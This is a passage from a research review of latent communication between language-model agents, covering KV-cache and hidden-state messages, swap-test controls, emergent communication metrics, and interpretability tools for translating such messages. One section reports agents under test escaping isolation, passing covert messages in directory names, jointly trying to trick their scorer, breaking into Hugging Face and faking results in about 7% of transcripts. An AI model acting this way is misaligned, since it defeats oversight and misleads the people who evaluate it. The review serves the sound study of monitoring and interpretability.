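KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the target ones, and the last term keeps the correction about as large as ordinary image tokens. The main version trains on 3,000 texts. All the models then encode the same 300 texts, and a regression finds the affine maps that match their messages.

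This is a working example of a hub, since a new model doesn't have to train with each partner. In a team of four models, some messages had to pass through two maps. The team scored 72.7% on 128 grade-school maths problems, compared with 57.8% when its members exchanged text.

### Which teams gained and which lost

Liu and colleagues tested models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, SmolVLM and LFM) in six teams on nine benchmarks. On average, Vision Wormhole was 6.0 percentage points more accurate than text and 1.69 times as fast. It was faster in 47 of the 54 combinations of team and benchmark, and both faster and more accurate in 36. Accuracy rose most on the two coding benchmarks, by 13.3 and 11.1 points.

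Five of the six teams scored higher on average than with text. One of these five, a team of Gemma and Qwen models, did worse on five of the nine benchmarks, including a drop from 53.3% to 48.0% on medical questions. Its average rose mainly because of two sets of competition mathematics with only 30 problems each. Without those two sets, its average would have fallen from 62.1% to 61.0%.

A "weakly supervised" version trained its encoders and decoders on only 90 texts. The table shows the average accuracy over the nine benchmarks for the two teams that tried it:

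| Team | Text | Vision Wormhole, 3,000 texts | Vision Wormhole, 90 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Qwen | 52.7% | 54.5% | 51.7% |
| SmolVLM and Qwen | 45.2% | 52.1% | 53.8% |

With 90 texts, the Gemma team lost accuracy on six benchmarks, while the SmolVLM team gained on all nine. The SmolVLM team also did slightly better with 90 texts than with 3,000, which suggests that differences of a point or two may not mean much.

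The paper also compares the teams with Qwen and SmolVLM working alone. For each model, it averages the scores of every team the model belongs to, and by this measure Vision Wormhole beats text for both. However, SmolVLM doesn't write the final answer in any of the six teams, so a team could beat SmolVLM alone just because a better model answers the question. A fairer baseline would be the final agent working without messages.

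A memory test gives more direct evidence that the messages carry specific content. One copy of Gemma read pairs of questions and answers and sent a message to another copy, which had to pick the answer to one of the questions. With a single pair, the second copy answered correctly every time using text and 88.9% of the time using Vision Wormhole's vectors. With 65 pairs, it answered correctly only 3.3% of the time using text messages of up to 256 tokens, compared with 26.7% using the vectors.

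All of these messages were about text, and neither the nine benchmarks nor the training of the encoders and decoders included images. The image input does seem to be a good place to insert vectors. Qwen's accuracy on grade-school maths was 75.8% when it received messages through the image input, but 60.2% when Liu and colleagues trained it to receive the same messages in place of ordinary text embeddings. They didn't test whether the messages could convey what a sender has seen. This might not work, because the encoder has learned to pass on only states that come from reading.

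### Messages about real images

Engineers who design wireless networks for robots want messages that carry images efficiently. *Token Communication-Assisted Collaborative Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that descriptions in ordinary language include details a robot doesn't need, and that the same event can be described in many ways.

*Transmission With Machine Language Tokens* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two agents. The sensor agent sees an image but gets only a vague description of the task, such as "This is a question related to colors in the image". The task agent has the exact question but no image. The sensor agent is based on the vision-language model LLaVA. A small network shrinks five of its last-layer hidden states from 4,096 numbers each to 256 or 512 (the paper gives both figures) before they are sent. The task agent, LLaMA2-7B, reads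 the resulting vectors before its question. As in DIAL, training uses the receiver's error to adjust the sender, with simulated radio noise between the two.

The sensor agent doesn't know the question, so its message has to cover whatever a question about colours might require. Five vectors were enough. Accuracy dropped sharply with fewer and didn't improve with more.

The vectors worked better than English descriptions, and when the signal was clear they also beat the original LLaVA with the full image. But Xiao and colleagues had trained their system on the same kinds of question, with 70,000 images in each of two datasets, and the original LLaVA had not been trained this way. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a better code from the benefit of the extra training.

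Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris (2026), in *Latent-Lens*, connected a small vision-language model, SmolVLM-256M, to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which handles only text. The sender processes the image and the question together. A program takes its hidden states for the last token, averages them over the early, middle and late layers, and converts the three averages into vectors that the receiver reads before the question. A small adapter helps the receiver use them. The table shows accuracy in percent on computer-drawn scenes (CLEVR) and real photographs (GQA):

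| Method | CLEVR | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained receiver, no image | 42.4 | 46.2 |
| Sender alone, without extra training | 58.6 | 41.8 |
| Sender's short answer as text, trained receiver | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Sender's description of the evidence as text, trained receiver | 69.5 | 58.2 |
| Three vectors, trained receiver | 81.0 | 65.4 |

In the first comparison with text, the sender sent only about one word of text. Asking it to describe the relevant evidence closed half the gap between text and vectors on CLEVR. On GQA, the vectors beat the short answers by 3.6 points, which is less than the 5.4-point standard deviation of the vectors' scores between runs.

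Unlike the sensor agent, this sender is given the question, so its vectors may mostly contain its answer. A simple classifier predicted the right CLEVR answer from the late-layer average 70.1% of the time. In a single run, one vector averaged over all the layers also did slightly better on CLEVR than three vectors, at 91.8% compared with 89.6%. That result is easier to explain if the receiver mainly needed a number or a colour than if it needed a detailed layout of the scene.

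Captioning is a better test of visual content because it involves no specific question. Shahdloo and colleagues used BLEU-4, a score out of 100 that counts short runs of words shared with human captions. The receiver scored 18.9 with the vectors and 12.7 without an image, so some visual content probably got through. The text version scored 2.4, partly because the sender wrote long descriptions in the wrong style and invented details. On CIDEr, a measure that gives more weight to distinctive words, the vectors scored 0.06 and text 0.02 on 200 images. Both scores are poor, since strong captioning systems usually score above 0.5.

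Agents can also send text and vectors together. In *LAVE* (2026), one model examines selected video frames and describes what it observes in text, while a program stores some of that model's keys and values with a record of where they came from. A planning model reads the text and retrieves the stored vectors relevant to its next decision. A person could read the text but not the vectors.

This line of work has much less evidence for sound than for images. Xiao and colleagues expect their design to work for any kind of input, but they tested only images. ImageBind's results with sound come mainly from classifying recordings and matching them to images or text, which doesn't show that one agent can act on what another has heard.

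## Whether the receiver uses what a message says

A message can contain information that its receiver never uses. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that a sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that the receiver behaves differently depending on the message it gets.

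Both definitions are loose because almost any network with a message input reacts to it a little, so researchers measure how much it reacts. Peters and colleagues loosen the second definition further by also counting an agent that processes a message and then disregards it. No test of behaviour could detect that processing.

### Two robots and a sign

Suppose a delivery van parks at either the left or the right door of a warehouse, and a sign shows which. Robot A reads the sign, sends "left" or "right" to Robot B, and drives to that door. B also reads the sign and drives to the same door. B's program receives A's messages but never uses them.

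If the van uses each door half the time, A's message gives one bit of information about A's own action (a measure called speaker consistency), which is the maximum for two doors. The message also gives one bit about B's action (instantaneous coordination). This second score is positive here because the sign causes both the message and B's action, yet Lowe and colleagues treat a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives, and that classifier would also predict B's door perfectly.

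The opposite error is also possible. Suppose B can't see the sign and relies on A. On half of the mornings B has to meet the van, and on the other half it has to take rubbish to the other door. B needs the message every time, but over many mornings "left" comes before each of B's two actions equally often, so instantaneous coordination is zero.

A better test is to change the message and keep everything else the same. If B still drives left after the message "right", it isn't listening. Lowe and colleagues turned this into a score, the causal influence of communication (CIC). For a receiver that observes *o*, it is

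CIC = Σₘ Σₐ p(m) · π(a | o, m) · log [π(a | o, m) / π̄(a | o)]

π(a | o, m) is the probability that the receiver takes action *a* after message *m*, π̄ is the average of that probability over all messages, and p(m) is the weight of each message. The final score averages this over many situations. With equal weights, the robot that ignores A scores 0 and the one that relies on A scores 1 bit, even when the rubbish mornings are included.

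Lowe and colleagues' published procedure weights each message by the sender's own probability of sending it. With those weights, both robots would score 0, because A never sends "right" when the sign points left. To detect listening in this case, a researcher has to try messages that the sender wouldn't send.

### Signals that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening in trained agents. In their game, two agents see a new table of random payoffs in each round, send each other one symbol, and then act at the same time. In the smallest version, each agent has two actions and four symbols to choose from.

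Each agent's messages were related to its next actions, even when no other agent received those messages. Speaker consistency, which measures this relationship, was 0.202, compared with about 0.001 for random messages. It was still 0.198 when the researchers trained the agents with every message replaced by a random symbol before delivery, so the original messages couldn't have helped the other agents.

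This happened because each agent computed its message and its action from the same internal layers, which had learned to separate situations by the best action. Any output connected to those layers tends to reflect the action, and even a message output that was never trained scored 0.171. With separate networks for messages and actions, the score fell to 0.028.

The receivers hardly reacted to the messages. Lowe and colleagues report an average causal influence of communication (CIC) of 1.408, on a scale where 1.386 means that the message has no effect. The agents had little reason to use the messages, since both could see the payoffs and the messages added almost no further information.

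Lowe and colleagues also warn against testing communication by switching off the channel after training. A network may fail only because an empty message is unfamiliar, even if the usual messages carry nothing useful. They recommend comparing agents trained from the start with a channel to agents trained from the start without one.

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used causal influence as a reward. A sender gets more reward the further its message moves another agent's action probabilities from their average over the messages it could have sent. If an agent would go left half the time on average and a message raises this to 90%, the influence is about 0.53 bits. In two games where agents gather apples, senders with this reward learned faster and their groups collected more for most of training.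 In one of the games, training messages on influence alone gave the best results.

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages must be useful if they influence the listener, because the listener is trained only on its own reward from the game and can learn to ignore useless ones. This argument doesn't apply to a pretrained language model that receives another model's KV cache. Unless the receiving model has been trained with such caches, it has had no chance to learn which ones to ignore, so a useless one could still change its answer.

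Evidence of signalling is easy to find in latent messages. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a study of a four-agent system, reports that the task and each agent's role can be recovered almost perfectly from the hidden states. This result does not show whether the next agent uses that information.

### Replacing a latent message

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied the swapping test to LatentMAS, which passes a growing KV cache along a chain of agents. They compared the final agent's accuracy with four kinds of input:

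1. no message;
2. a message the senders produced for another question from the same benchmark, of similar length;
3. a message the receiver produced itself, with the same amount of computation;
4. the real message.

The second condition splits the effect of communication into two parts. If *U* is accuracy, then

U(real) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(real) − U(other)]

The first part is the effect of getting any message from the senders, even one about the wrong question. The second is the effect of its being about the right question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the result for Qwen3-4B was

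−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

in percentage points. There were 300 trials, so the real messages led to three fewer correct answers than no message. That looks like a channel with no effect. But messages about other questions cost about 18 or 19 correct answers, and the right content recovered 15 or 16 of them. The receiver used the content, but mostly to make up for the harm of receiving a cache at all.

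MATH-500, a set of competition problems, gave a different result with the same model:

+15.00 = 8.33 + 6.67

More than half of the gain remained when the message was about another problem. If the evaluation had compared only the real message with no message, the whole 15-point gain would have seemed to come from communication.

The self-made message tests whether the benefit depends on a second agent. A message about the right question might help only because it gives the receiver the results of extra computation that the receiver could have done alone. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 2 points lower with the real message than with its own, although the uncertainty range includes zero. The content was useful, but there is no sign that it had to come from a second agent.

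With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the real message beat the self-made one by 10 points, which Zhang and Emu take as value added by a separate agent. But the real message also beat no message by 10 points, so the self-made message added nothing. Messages about other problems added 8.13 points over no message. Most of the separate agent's apparent value therefore didn't depend on its having worked on the receiver's problem. It might come from a general effect of the senders' caches, such as making the receiver finish its answer within the 2,048-token limit.

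The experiments are small, with 40 to 100 questions for each combination of model and benchmark. The MATH-500 results come from a single run, in which 10 points for the larger model equals four questions. The 95% interval for the 6.67 points of useful content is 0.42 to 12.50. Zhang and Emu designed the procedure for embeddings, hidden states and caches, but they report results only for LatentMAS with two Qwen3 models.

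### A larger audit

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a similar test on LatentMAS with 500 questions per benchmark and five runs of each. They swapped caches among the questions in each batch, so the receiver got the same collection of caches in both conditions and only the matching changed. They also ran the receiver without a cache for most of the Qwen3 settings, which makes it possible to split the effects as in the smaller study. All figures are in percentage points:

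| Model and benchmark | Any message, Zhang and Emu | Right content, Zhang and Emu | Any message, Cheng and colleagues | Right content, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −6.17 | +5.17 | −3.12 | +1.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +3.96 | −2.29 | +0.64 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | −2.97 | +2.34 | −7.56 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | −1.56 | +1.56 | +0.32 | −0.36 |
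| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +8.33 | +6.67 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +8.13 | +1.88 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | – | – | +10.60 | +0.40 |

The two studies agree on the direction of both effects for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, but the larger study found a much smaller benefit from the right content. The other content effects it measured were close to zero. On ARC-Challenge, the 4B model did over seven points better alone than with the real cache.

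A result near zero could just mean that a study was too small to detect an effect. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested whether they could rule out a content effect larger than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that LatentMAS's developers claim. They ruled it out for all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark they tried, but not for Mistral-Nemo-12B, though they found no advantage there either. These results don't cover coding, where LatentMAS's developers reported some of their largest gains, because the coding benchmarks have too few problems for the design.

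On the medical benchmark, MedQA, accuracy was 64.2% without a cache, 75.2% with the real cache and 74.8% with one from another question, so a cache can help even when its content isn't informative. Much of the gain seems to come from answering in the expected format. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 answers were in a form the scoring program couldn't read, compared with 34 with the real cache. Among the readable answers, 82% were right without a cache and 76% with the real one. This doesn't prove that the cache made the receiver worse at medicine, because the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions.

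### When the sender knows something the receiver doesn't

In all of these benchmarks, the receiver can see the question and often solve it alone. Cheng and colleagues also built a test that the receiver can't solve alone. The sender reads four made-up facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver sees only a signal word and has to choose which of four names it belongs to.

Here, accuracy depended heavily on the content of the cache. Qwen3-8B scored 100% with the real cache and 24%, about the same as guessing, when the sender had read irrelevant facts. With a cache from another example, it scored 11%, worse than guessing, because it followed the wrong facts. About 64% of its answers were the correct choice for the other example. The real cache also led to far higher accuracy in the four other models tested, including Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored about 85% with it.

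The same receiver can therefore read a cache in detail when it needs the information, yet gain almost nothing from the cache's content on an ordinary benchmark, where it doesn't. When Cheng and colleagues also put the facts in the receiver's prompt, it scored 100% even with the wrong cache.

This result doesn't establish that the sender's latent reasoning carried the facts, because the cache also includes the keys and values of the sender's prompt, which contains the facts. In a version of LatentMAS that discards the prompt's keys and values and keeps only the newest latent steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5%. Most of the outputs also became unreadable, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

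Two other systems did worse on the test. KVComm, which sends the cache of selected layers, scored about 32% with the real message and 23% with one from another example. Cache-to-Cache, which uses a trained adapter between different models, scored 23% with either message, so Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the receiver was getting the sender's facts. However, they tried only one pair of models, and private facts are a demanding test for Cache-to-Cache because it was built for models that have both read the same prompt.

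### Messages trained to carry facts

In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained a channel between agents that use diffusion language models. These models begin with a partly masked text and revise it over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. While they are still revising, the agents exchange messages of four vectors, each with 128 numbers. The researchers trained only the adapters that write and read the messages.

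The table gives accuracy in percent for three tasks in which each agent has information the other lacks:

| Task | No message | Another example's message | Real message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of made-up facts | 8.6 | 9.3 | 72.9 |
| Looking up a code in the other agent's table | 9.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Science questions (QASC) | 72.6 | 46.8 | 80.8 |

On the science questions, receiving any message at all caused a loss of 25.8 points, and having the right content in it caused a gain of 34.0, for a net gain of 8.2. The researchers also changed single facts on the sender's side, and in the lookup task the receiver gave the answer that matched the new fact every time.

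The timing of messages also mattered. On the science questions, one exchange just before the answer gave 87.8%, better than four exchanges along the way. In the lookup task, a single late exchange gave only 10.8%, because the agent with the table must first learn which code the other agent needs.

These results are strong evidence that the receiver uses the messages, but the training makes it harder to tell what the messages contain. For the science questions, training encouraged each message to preserve which of the eight options was correct. The sender could therefore have learned to send its best guess, which takes three bits, rather than the scientific fact it had read. The adapters are also specific to each task, and an early attempt to reuse them on other tasks had no detectable benefit.

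### The controls a claim needs

Each claim about a latent channel needs its own comparison:

| Claim | Conditions to compare |
|---|---|
| The receiver reacts to the message | Two different messages, with everything else unchanged |
| The content helps | The real message and one from another example |
| A second agent helps | The real message and one the receiver made with equal computation |
| Vectors are better than text | The real message and a text by the same sender, with equal training for both receivers |
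| A team is better than one model | The team and one model with all the same information and computation |

Testing whether the receiver uses a message's content requires swapping in a message from another example, because an empty or random message is not an adequate substitute. Random caches reduced accuracy to almost zero in nearly every setting Cheng and colleagues tried, while all-zero caches did no harm in some settings and severely reduced accuracy in others. Neither result shows whether the receiver needed the right content.

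Like the trained diffusion channel, Interlat has some evidence for the second claim, because its Qwen2.5-7B receiver did worse with hidden states from a different task. Cheng and colleagues point out this test, although Zhang and Emu list Interlat among the methods without one. Cheng and colleagues add that the receiver was trained to tell messages from the correct task apart from messages from another task, and that the two may differ in more than their content.

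A receiver can also pass without a swap if it has no other way to learn the answer. The translated caches that let one Qwen model solve maths problems only another had read pass this way, as does the landmark game in which a single hidden state conveyed a person's location. LatentMAS passes easily when the message carries private facts, but the benchmark gains its developers reported have mostly not passed. On ordinary benchmarks, the largest benefit from the right content was 6.67 points, for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. That result comes from 60 questions, and MATH-500 isn't one of the nine benchmarks the developers used. Zhang and Emu's comparison includes CIPHER, which sends averaged word embeddings, and ThoughtComm, which extracts shared thoughts from hidden states, but lists no test of this kind for either.

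There is less evidence for the last two claims. Zhang and Emu's self-made message is close to the single-agent control that LatentMAS lacks, but it was tested on only a few dozen questions per benchmark. Cheng and colleagues' receiver without a cache gets the same question as the team but less computation. Gazzaev and colleagues' results would be easier to judge if compared with those of a single agent that had read both agents' facts.

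None of the three studies tests a latent message against the sender's own text under equal conditions. Gazzaev and colleagues leave this to future work, and Cheng and colleagues explicitly decline to judge between the two media. One LatentMAS experiment replaced the cache with text but kept only the last 128 tokens. That version scored 85.5% on GSM8K, while the ordinary text agents scored 92.3%.

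The made-up facts would be a poor test for the comparison, since four short sentences are easy to copy into a message and the receiver already scores 100% when it reads them. A better task would give the sender a long document and hide the receiver's question until after the message is sent. The sender would then have to decide what to keep, and its text could be swapped in the same ways as its cache.

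## Interpretability: translating machine messages for people

Replacing one message with another can show that a receiver uses the message, but not what the message means in terms people understand. A message is readable if people understand it as sent. It is translatable if some procedure can put it into words, and the translation is faithful if those words match what the receiver acts on.

Suppose one warehouse robot tells another which parcel to fetch by sending a photograph of a box with a torn corner. The message is readable, because a person can pick out the box at a glance. But it isn't translatable if the only captioning program available turns the photograph into "a brown cardboard box", which fits forty boxes in the room.

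If the robot sends a vector instead, nobody can read it. An engineer might notice that this vector always goes with heavy parcels and write a program that translates it as "the heavy one". But if the staff keep heavy parcels on the bottom shelf, the receiver may have learned to treat the vector as "bottom shelf". The message would then be translatable, but the translation wouldn't be faithful. The mistake would show only when someone left a heavy parcel on the top shelf and the receiver went to the bottom one.

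Plain text can be unfaithful too. People can easily read "Please fetch the heavy one," but a receiver trained with the sender might react only to the number of words.

### What investigators could read

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws on more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include their written reasoning.

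The agents stored their messages as text in the names of directories in a shared software repository. Investigators could trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The investigators learned that the attack grew out of a joint effort to trick the program that scored the agents' tasks, and that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how that program worked.

Knowing English wasn't enough to understand the messages, though. The agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen a task's answer in a way they thought would disqualify them. They called a scorer "causal" if it checked how an agent had obtained its answer. METR at first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in a project and learned only on the third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

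The investigators also found individual entries hard to interpret without a lot of context, and there were far too many to read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, the agents under investigation had faked some of the recorded results. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

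If the agents had exchanged hidden states, the investigators would have needed a way to put those into words as well.

### Matching a message to a phrase

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed a way to translate the vectors that agents learn to exchange when they train together. Ordinary machine translation learns from texts that exist in both languages, but no such texts exist here because nobody speaks both English and the agents' code. The researchers instead match a message with a phrase if both lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

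The listener's belief comes from Bayes' rule. If *x* is the speaker's situation and *z* is the message, then

p(x | z) = p(z | x) · p(x) / Σₓ′ p(z | x′) · p(x′)

Here p(z | x) is how often the speaker sends *z* in situation *x*, and p(x) is how common that situation is. The same formula gives the belief that a human phrase *w* would produce. The distance between the two is

D(z, w) = Σₓ p(x | z) · ln [p(x | z) / p(x | w)]

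This distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the beliefs are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The full method averages the divergence over the contexts in which the message and the phrase are likely to occur.

In one of the games that Andreas and colleagues used, two cars have to cross an intersection without seeing each other. Suppose a message leads the listener to believe that the other car is in the intersection with probability 0.9 and outside it with probability 0.1, or (0.9, 0.1) for short. If "I'm crossing" induces (0.8, 0.2), its distance from the message is

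0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats

If "I'm waiting" induces (0.1, 0.9), its distance is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.978 − 0.220 = 1.76 nats

The best translation is therefore "I'm crossing", although the phrase conveys a little less certainty than the message.

### Why match beliefs and not actions

A translator could instead choose the phrase that makes the listener act correctly. Andreas and colleagues use an example with three shapes to show how this can mislead people. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The hexagon and the shape with few sides are large, while the other many-sided shape is small. The translator would therefore translate "hexagon" as "few", because that word leads the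 listener to pull the correct lever, even though a hexagon has many sides.

Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the right lever, but for a false reason. Matching beliefs gives "many", which is true but doesn't distinguish the hexagon from the small shape. If the shapes are equally likely, the distance from "hexagon" to "many" is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The distance to "few" is infinite because "few" rules out the hexagon.

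A translation that matches beliefs closely also limits how much reward the listener can lose. For a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, Andreas and colleagues prove that if the distance between beliefs is at most *D*, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in average reward. At 0.037 nats, that limit is about 0.27. At 0.69 nats, it is about 1.18, which is more than the whole reward, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in the hexagon example.

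More importantly, the translation may not be faithful to what the receiver understands, because the method infers the listener's beliefs from how the sender uses a message. It assumes that the listener knows this usage and reasons correctly. The method would still translate the warehouse vector as "the heavy one" if the real receiver had learned "bottom shelf" or ignored the message. Only an experiment on the receiver could detect this.

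### How well the translations worked

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on two referential games, one with colours and one with photographs of birds, and on the driving game. They recorded nearly 400 driving games between pairs of people, who exchanged more than 2,000 messages. The translator picked from words and phrases that people had used.

In the main test, a listener received a translated message and had to choose which of two situations the speaker had been in. Guessing would succeed half the time. For translations into English, the listener was a program trained to imitate human judgments, which agreed with real people 77% of the time in the driving game. These are the success rates for that game:

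| Method of translation | Agent's message, simulated human listener | Human message, agent listener |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase or message | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Most likely to occur in the same situations | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Closest in belief | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| None, speaker shares the listener's language | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Matching beliefs was the only method that beat guessing, but it still lost most of the information. A person who relied on these translations would often misunderstand the cars' messages.

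The method also did best in both referential games. In the colour game, the simulated listener did slightly better with the agents' translated messages than with messages from people. The agents had apparently found a better way to tell colours apart, and it remained better after translation.

Another test paired an agent with a recording of a human driver, whose messages were translated for the agent. Both cars reached their goals in 67% of games with belief matching, 67% with the most likely message and 64% with random messages. Driving success is therefore a poor measure of translation quality in this game.

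### A concept without a word

Agents can also have concepts for which people have no word. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents, for example, represented a cabin in a field and a telephone almost identically. Suppose a sender uses one message for exactly these two things, in a world where a cabin, a telephone, a barn and a radio are equally likely. The table shows the beliefs that four English phrases would induce, and how far each is from the message:

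| Message or phrase | Cabin | Telephone | Barn | Radio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's message | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | – |
| "a building" | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | infinite |
| "a device" | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | infinite |
| "an object" | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0.69 |
| "a cabin or a telephone" | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the first three phrases are available, the method chooses "an object", which is true but useless. Someone who saw only this translation might conclude that the agents' message was vague. The distance of 0.69 nats shows that the phrase leaves out one bit of information. Because this kind of translator always returns the closest phrase, however poor the match, it should report the distance too.

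The translation "a cabin or a telephone" meets the criterion perfectly, but it lists the examples without explaining what they have in common. Someone who read it couldn't predict whether the sender would use the same message for a lighthouse. A translation can therefore meet the criterion, and leave people with the right beliefs about known cases, without conveying the concept.

Concepts that people rarely mention are less of a problem. A method based on how often messages and phrases occur together tends to pick a common phrase, whereas belief matching can find an uncommon one if its meaning fits. But Andreas and colleagues used a fixed list of phrases and left composing new ones to future work.

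### Asking a model about hidden states

More recent tools use language models to generate descriptions of hidden states. Patchscopes, from 2024, inserts a hidden state from one prompt into another prompt, which the same model then continues in words without special training. LatentQA, also from 2024, trains a model to answer questions about hidden states.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained LatentQA models on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will describe. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and placeholder tokens for the hidden states. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each hidden state *v* to the oracle's own vector *h* at a placeholder:

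h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as *h*, so hidden states from different layers have a similar influence. From about a million training examples, the oracle learned to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones whose hidden states it received.

An oracle might answer correctly by reconstructing the text the model was processing, rather than by interpreting the model's internal states. Researchers call this text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on models with hidden knowledge that doesn't appear in the prompt. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that analyzes a model's internals.

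In another test, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the prompt contained only a name. Oracles for the three open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with about 5% without training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. So oracles can sometimes find information that isn't in the text, but they are often wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence.

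In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make oracles' answers more specific and accurate. Their most useful change was a new set of training questions. Another language model split a piece of written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, and the oracle had to answer from the hidden states of the first. Together with three smaller changes, these questions raised the score on the researchers' own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, after correction for guessing. The researchers still call the gain in capability marginal and say that oracles hallucinate frequently.

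Asking repeatedly can filter out some errors. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. In 1,000 cases, the filter would keep about 183 of the correct answers, while single answers would give 466. The filter is therefore better suited to an investigator who needs a few dependable leads than to one who needs a complete account.

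### Turning a description back into a vector

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool that doesn't need questions with known answers. One network, the verbaliser, describes a hidden state in words. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training reduces

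‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here *h* is the hidden state, V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor. If the reconstruction is good, the description carries much of the information in *h*. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in hidden states. The rest was missing from the descriptions, or the reconstructor couldn't extract it from them.

Like the sender and receiver in a referential game, the two networks could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes should have ruined the reconstruction if the information had been hidden in the choice or order of words, but they reduced its quality only slightly. This is good evidence that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

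The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched what the model acted on. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, made related edits, and passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two output vectors to the model's hidden state changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

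That effect could have come just from making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this explanation. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often, even though the edit didn't mention any possible answer.

The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, while writing quality declined. Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, so a false but related detail may persist because it helps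 produce roughly the right vector.

### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a calculation instead of a second language model. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

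The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change to a hidden state at layer ℓ affects the final hidden states of the same token and later ones. It is an average over a thousand texts, so it reflects the model's general tendencies more than its use of a concept in one sentence. Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers knew how that model had been trained, so this case provides a partial check on the lens.

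The researchers also suppressed the representations that the lens picks out. The model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests that the model uses these representations and that the lens doesn't just produce plausible labels.

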